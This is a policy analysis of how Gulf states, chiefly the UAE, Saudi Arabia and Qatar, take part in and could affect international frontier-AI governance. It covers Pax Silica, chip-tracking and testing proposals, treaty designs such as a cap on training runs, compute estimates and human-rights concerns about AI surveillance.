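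The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout. In much of the AI literature, that term means a system far more capable than people. Here it mostly means ordinary AI, because the Trump administration requires American officials to use the term, as The National explains. A footnote says that for some participants it means artificial intelligence.

The signatories agreed on two categories to protect, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. That definition very probably covers AI chips and the weights of a frontier model. Critical infrastructure includes the physical and digital systems behind AI supply chains, such as ports, communications and energy networks. A large data centre in Abu Dhabi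 would probably count as critical infrastructure.

Shared definitions can be useful. If one government counts only chips as "sensitive technology" while another also counts software and technical knowledge, a company can move software through the first country without breaking any local rule. But the declaration does not set a common list of controlled items or require members to change their own lists. It also does not define who counts as hostile, so the UAE could sign and still let its telecoms companies buy from Huawei.

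The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI itself. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, or by about May 2027. The declaration has no budget, voting procedure, inspection power or penalty.

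The group on security and resilience is the closest to frontier AI governance. Judging by the retreat, it may focus mainly on theft and attacks. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, discussed protecting AI models with the president of the security company CrowdStrike, and protecting infrastructure with The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. Both subjects matter to the UAE, which Iran has attacked, but a government could protect a model well without knowing whether the model itself might behave dangerously.

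### A chip-tracking proposal from G42

The UAE has also tried to influence how Pax Silica members monitor chips. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where American AI chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised, according to Middle East AI News. It would use cryptographic records, which are hard to alter unnoticed, instead of periodic audits. G42 offered it as a model that other Pax Silica countries could copy.

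Continuous records could reveal violations that occur between audits. If auditors visit every three months, an operator could rent thousands of chips to a prohibited customer for six weeks and return them to normal use before the next visit. A complete record would show those six weeks of use, but not necessarily that the customer was a front company, so G42 would still have to check ownership.

The other difficulty is that G42 would be monitoring itself. Outsiders could trust the records only if someone else could inspect the system and confirm that it covered every chip. If the United States or a joint inspection body could do this, G42's proposal might produce better evidence than ordinary licence conditions do. The San Francisco Declaration does not mention the system, and Pax Silica's members have not announced that they will adopt it, so it is still only a UAE proposal.

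### Direct talks with Washington, and the US–China dialogue

The UAE may have more influence in a smaller forum. On 26 March 2026 Helberg and the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, chaired the first meeting of a working group under the two countries' AI Acceleration Partnership. Emirati companies took part. The American side included the State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury departments and the White House science office, according to a press release on UAE Preferred. These departments are among those that decide on chip exports and review foreign investments, so the UAE can raise a problem with several of them at once.

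The UAE's investment minister, Al Hajeri, led its delegation to the June summit and brought G42, Core42 and MGX with him. According to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), he said the UAE would support Pax Silica "through investments, shared projects" and the trust the two countries had built.

Gulf states have no announced role in the AI talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. They are the only parties. A Gulf government could still pass messages or host meetings, as Qatar has done in other disputes, but neither the United States nor China has said it wants this.

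### What do Gulf officials want?

Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, set out the Emirati position at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026. "Nobody is going to slow down," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He thought governments should build independent systems to test frontier models instead of waiting for a slowdown.

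Al Bannai argued that a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe. He asked for outside reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology. Outside review matters because a developer under pressure to release a product has a reason to interpret doubtful test results favorably. His proposals would require more from developers than the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own limits and judge whether it has met them.

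But his proposal leaves out who would test the models and what would happen if one failed. A developer may release a failed model anyway if the tester can only publish its findings. A government would have to give the tester the power to block a release, and developers may then move to countries where testers lack that power. Countries also have less reason to accept a veto over their own models if they believe, as Al Bannai does, that everyone is pushing ahead "at full steam."

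He also wanted stricter checks where AI could do more damage, such as in a hospital or traffic control rather than in writing emails. That is sensible for many products, but it misses some dangers from frontier models. A model that can find new ways into computer networks is dangerous even if its developer sells it as an email assistant. Someone therefore has to test what a model can do before its official use is known, and ideally before anyone can steal it.

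Al Bannai's forecast that nobody will slow down also suits Abu Dhabi's interests. MGX owns shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and G42 is building data centres for them. He may still be right, but his government would have reasons to oppose a slowdown even if one were possible. Governments that treat a slowdown as impossible are unlikely to help arrange one.

His own position shows how difficult independence would be, because he oversees a developer as secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of TII. When CNN's Becky Anderson asked him in an interview how a government could check itself while acting as investor, regulator, customer and builder, he acknowledged the tension but said that waiting was not an option. TII is building AgentGuard, a product to block harmful actions by AI agents, but he admitted that it would not catch every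 failure.

Al Bannai thinks sovereign AI requires a country to understand a model and be able to test and modify it, because otherwise the country is "a hostage" to whoever supplied the system. The UAE's own Falcon models meet that standard, but OpenAI's models at Stargate UAE do not, because OpenAI keeps control of the weights. Greater access would help governments test models, but it would also create more copies that someone could steal or misuse.

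### What rules apply at home?

Gulf governments regulate AI less strictly than Al Bannai's remarks on testing might suggest. The UAE has no general law requiring an independent test before a developer trains or releases a frontier model. Its 2024 charter on AI sets out 12 principles, including safety, transparency and human oversight, but creates no penalties. Companies must still obey rules on matters such as personal data.

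Sheikh Tahnoon chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops the emirate's AI policy. Its members have included Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive. They know the subject, and they can make decisions quickly, which Al Bannai described as one of the UAE's main advantages. But they would also have to judge rules that could raise G42's costs or delay MGX's returns. An outside tester that relied on them for its budget and permission to operate would not be fully independent.

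Saudi Arabia relies mainly on ethical principles and guidance from its Data and AI Authority, together with a binding data-protection law. The country's draft law on data centres under foreign jurisdiction covers who may access data but doesn't address the dangers of a model. Qatar also has general guidelines, and in 2024 its central bank adopted stricter ones for financial firms, which require approval for high-risk uses of AI. These provide a check on a bank's lending system but don't cover QIA's investment in Anthropic.

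The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Falcon 180B's training used less than half the threshold. Strict rules for frontier training would therefore have had little effect on Gulf laboratories so far, but they could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to train its next model in Abu Dhabi.

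The UAE can ask for more internationally than it requires at home without being hypocritical, because common tests work better if many countries use them, and a small country may reasonably want to avoid inventing its own. But the UAE could make its request for common tests more convincing by having an outside institute test Falcon models and publish the results. This would not require a treaty, and TII already made a similar commitment in Seoul, where developers promised to consider independent evaluations.

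### Does investment explain the seats?

The record does not fit well with the idea that investment gets countries places in AI governance bodies. If investment had this effect, large investors should belong to more of these bodies than countries that invest little, and they should join after they start investing.

| State | Known state investment in frontier AI | Pax Silica | Founder of the safety institute network |
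|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | Yes | No |
| Qatar | Invested in Anthropic and xAI | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | $3 billion in xAI, now SpaceX shares | No | No |
| Kuwait | Partner in a data-centre investment group | No | No |
| Singapore | More than $4.5 billion in Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Costa Rica | None known | Yes | No |
| Kenya | None known | Not listed in June 2026 | Yes |

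Costa Rica and Panama are in Pax Silica, but Saudi Arabia, which has far more money to invest, is not. Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes without any known stake in a frontier developer. Wealth is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a seat. Seven countries are too few to support a statistical conclusion. A government may also stay out by choice, so its absence does not prove that it was refused a seat.

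Timing is also a problem for the theory. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, four months before Abu Dhabi created MGX and before any known Gulf purchase of shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. TII had released Falcon 180B two months before the summit, which gave Britain a good reason to include the UAE.

Other Gulf investment could still have influenced who took part in the Bletchley summit. Mubadala had agreed in 2021 to invest £10 billion in Britain over five years. But Qatar pledged about the same amount in 2022 and did not sign the declaration. This suggests that the summit's organisers were not simply rewarding investors, though the comparison is imperfect because Qatar had no AI model like the UAE's Falcon and, unlike Saudi Arabia, was not a G20 member.

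Pax Silica offers the best evidence that money affects who takes part in AI governance. Varghese reports that the State Department called the UAE "an indispensable partner" and cited its role in energy, investment and technological development. Qatar signed four months after QIA invested in Anthropic. Neither fact isolates the effect of investing in frontier developers, because both countries also have energy, close military ties with Washington and plans to build data centres.

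Diplomacy probably mattered too. Helberg said bringing Qatar and Israel into one American-led group "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation", The National reported. Saudi Arabia already had its own agreement with Washington, so it needed the group less. In June, when American officials still had the Iran war in mind, Helberg praised the UAE's courage and said its AI partnership with the United States had become "even more meaningful" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)).

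Investment seems to explain what the UAE can do in a group better than it explains whether the UAE can join. A country with no sovereign wealth fund could sign the Pax Silica Declaration, but it could not bring an investor like MGX to the summit or offer to finance shared projects. It would also have little reason to send an investment minister to meet five American departments. Gulf money would be most likely to affect American policy through Al Suwaidi's working group, which publishes very little about what either side asks for.

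## Which AI agreements would need Gulf states to join?

The AI bodies that Gulf states belong to today require so little of their members that none would fail if a Gulf state left. If an agreement put real limits on frontier AI, however, a Gulf state might weaken it by staying outside as a holdout. How much damage a Gulf holdout could do depends on what the agreement tries to control.

| Design | What a Gulf holdout could do | Who could stop it | Would the agreement fail without the Gulf? |
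|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or pause on large training runs | Host barred runs, or pay for them elsewhere | The US, through chip licences and its own companies | Possibly, if Gulf firms can run large clusters themselves |
| Common safety standards for developers | Shelter or fund a developer that rejects them | The developer's home government; large markets | Probably not |
| Club that controls chip supply | Keep or resell chips it already has; hold back helium | Governments of chip-making countries | No, if the club starts early |
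| Open UN-style convention | Block consensus or refuse to ratify | A majority, if the rules allow a vote | Only if the text makes its ratification a condition |

### A cap on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty to cap the computation used in AI training runs. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need none.

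These limits are low enough to affect the Gulf's own labs. Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's TII, was trained with nearly four times the maximum number of operations. The Saudi model ALLaM, at about 10²³ operations, would have needed the consent of both the US and China. A Gulf government that signed would give up some of its own research, as well as income from hosting other people's research, unless the treaty's technical body granted it an exception.

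The draft also requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and open it to inspection. One rack of 72 GB300s, which G42 and HUMAIN have permission to buy, equals about 180 H100s, so every large AI data centre in the Gulf would be covered.

A Gulf member would have to obey these rules but could not block changes to them. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can amend the treaty if its members agree. It can invite other states to its discussions and admit new members, perhaps including states with particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because a treaty is easier to update when fewer governments have to agree. So Abu Dhabi's best chance to get something in return for joining would come before it signed.

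A Gulf state that refused to sign an agreement could host a training run that members had banned at home. MIRI lists other problems that holdouts cause: researchers can move to them, companies inside the agreement lose business to rivals outside it, and a member can secretly send its own banned work abroad. According to ECFR, the Gulf states present themselves as a neutral hub that can attract model training which might not be viable in more politically divided places.

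Funding banned work elsewhere would be harder. The draft forbids members to fund or host prohibited research, so MGX could fund it only if the UAE stayed out of the treaty. MGX would also need a developer in another non-member country with plenty of chips. Few such countries would be left if the United States, China and their main partners had all joined.

### How long would a barred run take?

Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest training estimate that the research organisation Epoch AI had published as of September 2025. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 10²⁰ operations a second and complete a run of that size in about 58 days.

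The assumed rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip is realistic for the GB300, which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. The rate assumes that chips do useful work at 40 per cent of peak speed, because they spend part of a training run waiting for data from one another. The older H100 could not reach it, because its peak is only 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At 40 per cent of that peak, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days.

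The calculation also assumes that all the chips work on one job without interruption. If breakdowns took up a tenth of the time, the run would take 64 days. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW might power only 80,000 chips once cooling is included, which would lengthen the run to 72 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic could shorten the run considerably, but it would not let a developer avoid the cap, because the draft has two ways of counting operations and uses the higher total.

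| Limit or run | Operations | 100,000 chips | 6,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed under the MIRI draft | 10²² | 100 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Ban under the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 2.8 hours | 46 hours |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 19 days |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 12 days | 6 months |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58 days | 2.6 years |

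The last column uses the number of chips in HUMAIN's first delivery under its new Nvidia agreement. Even that modest cluster could exceed the MIRI limit in two days. The newest frontier models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, and a run ten times as large as Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 chips for 19 months, or a full 1 GW cluster of 500,000 chips for nearly four months. A treaty with a lower limit therefore has to cover more Gulf data centres.

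Under the draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the maximum. Such inspections would therefore be too slow to prevent a violation at a large site. Scher and colleagues also propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later putting devices on the chips that reveal what the chips are doing.

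Cutting off the supply of new chips would be slower still. MIRI expects a holdout's stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. But a site that started with 100,000 chips and lost a fifth of its remaining chips each year would still have 80,000 after one year and about 33,000 after five. Meanwhile, on the estimate Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After a year, the site would have 0.8 times as many chips but could do about three times as much with each, so its effective training capacity would grow about 2.4-fold. This is one reason the draft restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

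### Who could order the run?

OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the first Stargate cluster. The Emirati government could cut off the cluster's electricity, but that would not force the companies to train a particular model. If they withdrew, the government would have to find people to restart the cluster with other software, then keep it running for two months while Washington blocked spare parts.

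G42 is in a better position to follow an order from Abu Dhabi. Its known 2025 approval covers up to 35,000 GB300s. If all of them had arrived and G42 connected them in one cluster, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 165 days, but a run of 10²⁴ operations would take only eight hours. Abu Dhabi could therefore probably break a very low cap by itself if it was willing to lose its supply of American chips. A frontier training run would be much harder, because few people in the Gulf have experience of one.

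If an AI agreement banned a computing job, the US government could order OpenAI not to run it in Abu Dhabi, whether or not the UAE had signed the agreement. It could also suspend G42's chip exemption. For the US, Emirati membership may add little to these powers.

If only the United States and China signed a treaty, China would worry that American companies might use sites in the UAE to do what they had promised not to do at home, with the US government's quiet approval. Chinese inspectors would have no right to enter a site in a state outside the treaty. China might therefore insist that the UAE join, even if the United States thought it unnecessary, and the UAE could ask both countries for something in return for joining.

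A state can admit inspectors without becoming a full member of an agreement. Scher and colleagues give the example of Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement could allow Chinese or international inspectors into Stargate UAE, though Abu Dhabi would still have to agree because the site is on its territory.

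As a last resort, after trying sanctions and other pressure where time allowed, members could use what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The threat of an American strike on a Gulf site is hard to believe, because the chips may belong to American companies, Stargate is near a base with American troops, and the United States would have easier ways to stop a training run.

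### Safety standards for developers

Governments could instead hold frontier developers worldwide to duties like those in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, which apply only in the EU market. This would affect the Gulf less than a cap would, because the duties would fall on the company that makes the model, not the country that houses its chips. OpenAI, for example, would have the same duties whether its chips were in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

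Most countries regulate AI less strictly than the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models. A standard for frontier developers could start without most of these jurisdictions, as long as it bound the United States and China, where the developers are.

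Whether a state that does not join would receive less safe models is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere, changing only the accompanying documents. The opposing argument is that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a weaker version for another market would cost more than it saved. On either view, the UAE's absence would do little harm to anyone else, because the UAE could not make OpenAI remove a safeguard in Europe.

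A developer might use money from MGX to move to Abu Dhabi and escape the standards. It would still want American chips and access to American and European customers, and American and European governments could make these conditional on compliance. TII is a more realistic concern in the longer run because it already has chips and staff and publishes Falcon models for anyone to download. If it released a dangerous model, no government could recall the copies. But Falcon 180B used only about 4% of the computation that California's law sets as the threshold for a frontier model, so TII would have to train models with far more computation before its absence undermined a standard for frontier developers.

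### A club that controls chip supply

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other state with advanced chip factories first negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip manufacturers in those states would build hardware into AI chips to report each owner's computation to the agency. States outside the agreement would lose access to high-end chips.

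No Gulf state would be a founder under this rule. Abu Dhabi controls GlobalFoundries, but the company's factories are abroad and do not make leading AI processors. A Gulf government that refused to join would mainly hurt itself, because G42 and HUMAIN could not buy the chips their plans depend on. This design needs members that have factories and essential machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

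Chips that reached the Gulf before the club began would be a problem because they would lack the reporting hardware. Scher and colleagues warn that an owner might also refuse to update its chips' software, and that inspectors can't check chips without knowing where they are. The July 2026 exemption for the UAE has no annual limit, so each year without an agreement could increase both the number of chips the club can't track and Abu Dhabi's bargaining power.

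The Gulf also supplies materials that chip makers need. Qatar produces more than a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use, and sells natural gas to Taiwan, which gets over 40 per cent of its electricity from gas. A Qatari threat to withhold either would put pressure on the club much faster than a threat to sell shares in Anthropic. But if Qatar carried out the threat, it would lose income and probably American protection, and buyers would turn to other suppliers, including the United States. The threat would be much more useful for getting better membership terms than for preventing the club from forming.

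All of this assumes that China joins. If it did not, a Gulf state that stayed out could fall back on Huawei's chips, which would be far better than having no chips.

### An open convention

A convention open to every country would give Gulf states the most formal power but perhaps the least practical influence. If negotiators decide by consensus, any state, including Saudi Arabia, can hold up the text with a single objection. The other states usually get around this by calling a vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within days the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

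A vote cannot make a state ratify, however, so drafters must decide whose ratification the treaty needs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. If an AI convention had a similar list of countries with large data centres, the UAE could block it by not ratifying. Requiring only a set number of ratifications, from any states, would avoid this, but the treaty could then take effect without the countries whose participation matters.

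The Council of Europe's AI convention is open to countries outside the Council, but only a narrow range of them helped negotiate it. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven took part, five from Latin America and the rest high-income OECD members. No Gulf state was among them. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. A Gulf state that joined now would be accepting wording negotiated by other governments.

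### Counting when the Gulf is needed

The Shapley–Shubik index is a simple way to compare how much different agreements depend on one party. It is calculated from every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. In each order, one party turns a group that was too small into one that is sufficient. A party's score is the fraction of orders in which it does this.

Suppose an agreement needs the United States, China and the Gulf all to join. They can join in six possible orders, and the last to join always completes the agreement. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

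If American licences already bind Gulf data centres, the United States and China are enough for an agreement, and whether the Gulf joins never makes a difference. The Gulf scores 0, and the United States and China score 1/2 each.

Finally, suppose the agreement needs the United States, China and either the Gulf or one substitute. The four parties can join in 24 different orders. The Gulf completes the group in only two of them, where both powers join before it and the substitute joins after it.

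| What is enough for an agreement | United States | China | Gulf | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parties | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | None |
| The United States and China | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | None |
| The United States, China and one of the other two | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The substitute case fits a ban on training least well of the three. A developer who wants to break a ban needs only one willing host, so the treaty has to cover both the Gulf and the substitute. All four parties would then score 1/4. A substitute makes the Gulf less important when members want something that one country can provide alone, such as money or a neutral site. Scher and colleagues mention one such possibility, which is not in their draft. The United States and China could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either power withdrew. A Gulf state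 could offer to be a host, but so could Singapore, and neither power would have to worry about Iranian missiles there.

These scores are an illustration, not a forecast. The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, although real talks would probably begin with Washington and Beijing, and it ignores what each side would lose if the talks failed. It also gives odd results when the number of parties changes. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia both had to join separately, each would score 1/4, so the Gulf's combined score would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 without either state gaining any chips. Treating them as one party is doubtful, though, since they are building competing data centres and have separate deals with Washington.

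The score depends heavily on whether American licences control what happens at Gulf sites. They probably do for most of the planned chips, as long as the United States wants the treaty to work. They would no longer do so if Washington wanted to cheat, or if a Gulf state had enough chips and skilled staff to keep operating after being cut off.

### Can a Gulf state swing?

A swing state is a state outside the two leading AI powers whose choice of partner changes the balance between them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some middle powers can use this position to shape AI governance. She notes that even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so the United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims. Governments instead rely on audits and certificates, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without knowing exactly why a medicine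 works. A country that both sides trust to run these checks can gain influence.

Tran describes three strategies, which she illustrates with South Korea, Singapore and India. A state can delay its commitments and keep links with both sides. It can side with one power on some matters but not others. Or it can help rival systems accept each other's rules and tests.

The Gulf states already use the first two. Saudi Arabia buys from both American and Chinese technology companies, and the UAE let G42 break with Huawei while Emirati telecoms companies kept buying from it. They use the third much less. Neither country has a testing institute whose results Washington and Beijing both accept, and G42's plan to track its own chips would require others to trust G42 to monitor itself. Singapore, a founder of the network of AI safety institutes, is better placed to be this kind of intermediary.

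One objection is that the UAE cannot act as a swing state while it depends on chips that the United States can withhold. G42's exemption expires in April 2027. If Abu Dhabi sided with China in a dispute over a training cap, it could lose most of its planned capacity, and Huawei could replace only part of it. On this view, the UAE already sided with the United States when it accepted Washington's conditions.

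The objection is convincing for chips, but Gulf states still have choices. They can vote against Washington at the UN, invest in France's Mistral, refuse inspectors or ask for more before they agree. The United States also gave the UAE better access to chips in 2026 after receiving its help in the war against Iran, so each depended on the other. A Gulf state can probably change the terms on which it supports the American side, but it would lose a lot by switching sides.

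The formal model in *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) gives more support to keeping several partners. In it, a government opens its AI sector to foreign partners until the benefit of a little more openness equals the added risk of depending on them. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the model supports partial openness with safeguards. But it assumes that a government can adjust openness gradually along a single scale. If the UAE took even a small step towards China, the United States could withdraw many chips at once. When one partner can react like that, the best choice may be to stay well inside that partner's limits.

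### Coalitions of middle powers

Gulf states might have more influence as part of a group. Forethought argues that the United States needs middle powers to beat China, and that they should use this as leverage. It mainly advises liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, some of which have technology that American developers could not easily replace. The Gulf offers money, energy and sites, which are useful but easier to find elsewhere.

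Middle powers could also try to start a treaty without either superpower. Members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and refuse to buy AI services from them, with penalties that grew as an outsider came closer to superintelligence. The treaty might take effect once members had, for example, a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. The six Gulf states have about 2 per cent of the world's GDP and less than 1 per cent of its people, so members could reach both targets without them. The Gulf states could still help other members by lending money or supplying energy if Washington or Beijing retaliated.

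Gulf states would be easy to pressure into leaving an AI coalition. The United States could offer the UAE a permanent chip exemption in exchange for staying out, or threaten to let G42's exemption lapse. The UAE would then have to choose between a new coalition and the country that supplies its chips and much of its air defence. It seems unlikely to choose the coalition unless its leaders had become very worried about AI itself.

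Others doubt that middle powers can restrain frontier developers at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks the AI governance community has misread what these countries can realistically achieve, and that the practical work lies in governing how companies and governments deploy AI models. They also report Chatham House's conclusion that serious global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Schwab and colleagues accept that single middle powers cannot write binding treaties for frontier laboratories, but think they can build the testing and reporting systems that such treaties would need. Unlike most countries in this debate, the Gulf states have buildings on their land that a treaty might need access to, which gives them a reason to be in the talks even if Leicht is right about the others.

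### What does it cost to add parties?

Every additional party makes talks slower. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while twenty have 190. If each government had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all would accept it would be 90 per cent with two governments and 36 per cent with twenty. Real governments influence one another, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows why negotiators try to limit the number of vetoes.

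A party whose consent is essential can also demand concessions in return. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. When the United States pulled out, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and most observers linked that deal to Russia's ratification of the protocol that autumn.

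A Gulf government in Russia's position might ask for secure access to chips, a defence commitment or a seat on the council. MIRI suggests incentives such as use of members' computing clusters, technical help and a share of the costs. These would attract a poorer country more than the UAE, which has money and is building its own clusters. The penalties MIRI proposes may matter more. Members would refuse AI services from holdouts, a serious threat to HUMAIN, which hopes to sell computing to customers abroad.

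Offering holdouts incentives to join a treaty would give governments a reason to buy more chips before the treaty exists, if they expect the states with the most chips to get the best terms. Abu Dhabi could gain bargaining power this way without planning to, because even a campus built for commercial reasons would let it demand more in return for signing.

Negotiators also have to choose when to invite Gulf states. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence in which the United States and China first make a joint declaration and begin monitoring AI chips, possibly with like-minded countries. The two powers then exchange confidential information, including the locations and capacities of data centres, while other countries begin to disclose theirs voluntarily. Negotiations on the ban come third. Starting with two parties avoids a long argument over which countries to include. MIRI adds that the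 founders would pay for monitoring when it was most expensive, making it cheaper for smaller states to join later.

But waiting could make it harder for Gulf states to join. The UAE is still revising its plans for the 5 GW campus, so engineers could add inspection rooms and monitoring equipment at little extra cost. Once the buildings opened, owners and tenants would have contracts to protect. The UAE would also risk more by joining then, because the draft would require a state that later withdrew to give up or disable its large clusters.

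The draft's timetable leaves another gap. Members have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to list their clusters and move them to declared sites. A holdout with 100,000 chips could complete two runs the size of Grok 4's in that time. The United States and China would therefore want commitments from any country with a large cluster before the ban began, even if that country did not help write the treaty.

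The two powers could agree on the limits between themselves and consult Gulf governments early about inspections, without giving them a veto. In the meantime, Washington could write inspection rights into chip approvals, for example when G42's comes up for renewal in April 2027. The UAE would have good reason to resist, since it could later ask for something in return for those rights in treaty negotiations.

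## Should Gulf governments help set the rules for frontier AI?

A government can take part in an AI governance body in several ways. An observer attends meetings, reads drafts and speaks, but cannot stop a decision. A voting member can defeat a proposal if enough other members also vote against it, and a member with a veto can do so alone. A state can also agree to let outsiders inspect what happens on its territory, with or without having a say over the rules.

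Nuclear oversight already separates accepting inspections from helping to set the rules. Almost every country without nuclear weapons admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but only 35 countries at a time sit on the agency's board, and none has a veto. When the board voted in 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, Iran was admitting inspectors to its nuclear plants but had no vote on the board. So even if Abu Dhabi ought to open its data centres to inspectors, it does not follow that it should help decide what they look for.

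### Surveillance and repression

People who object to a large Gulf role on human rights grounds argue that Gulf governments already use digital tools against their critics, that better AI would make those tools more effective, and that a say in the rules would help the governments keep using them.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received text messages with links that would have installed Pegasus spyware on his phone. A UAE court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 for his online posts. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign rivals. Later that year The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app, an Emirati spying tool. The Associated Press reported that company records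 listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder. ToTok denied spying on its users.

In 2022, a Saudi appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her tweets. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. Foreign companies also help enforce Saudi censorship. At the government's request, Meta, X, Google, Snap and TikTok have restricted access in the kingdom to more than 300 accounts, including those of exiled dissidents and some American citizens, according to *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (2026), a statement by DAWN, a group founded by the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi Arabia ranked fourth and the UAE fifth out of 179 countries for government filtering of political information online in 2025, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq ranks 77th in online political censorship*.

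AI could combine such tools. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes governments merging facial recognition, digital identity cards and social media monitoring, so that officials can reconstruct where a person went and whom they met long afterwards. Its detailed cases are Russian. In one, the authorities used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner in Astrakhan who had written "No to War" on buildings, and the pensioner received three years of restricted freedom.

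By a rough calculation, a government could use about 50 chips running a language model to read as many messages in a day as 250,000 officials could. This assumes that ten million people each send 50 messages a day and that one official can read 2,000 a day. At 50 tokens a message, a model the size of TII's largest Falcon-H1 would need 1.7 × 10²¹ operations to read them all, and each chip would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The government would still need access to the messages, and the model would make mistakes.

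The same calculation weakens the third premise. A government can spy on its citizens with 50 chips and a model it can download for free. It does not need a seat in an AI governance body to do this, and keeping it out would not take the chips away. Even MIRI's very strict cap on training runs would leave existing models in use.

However, the third premise does hold for a body that regulates how governments use AI. One precedent is the UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024 after negotiations that Russia initiated. It provides for countries to share electronic evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected that some governments impose such sentences on their critics. A country may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish political opinion, but a willing government can still cooperate. If Gulf governments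 had a vote on AI surveillance rules, they might secure wording that leaves similar room to target critics.

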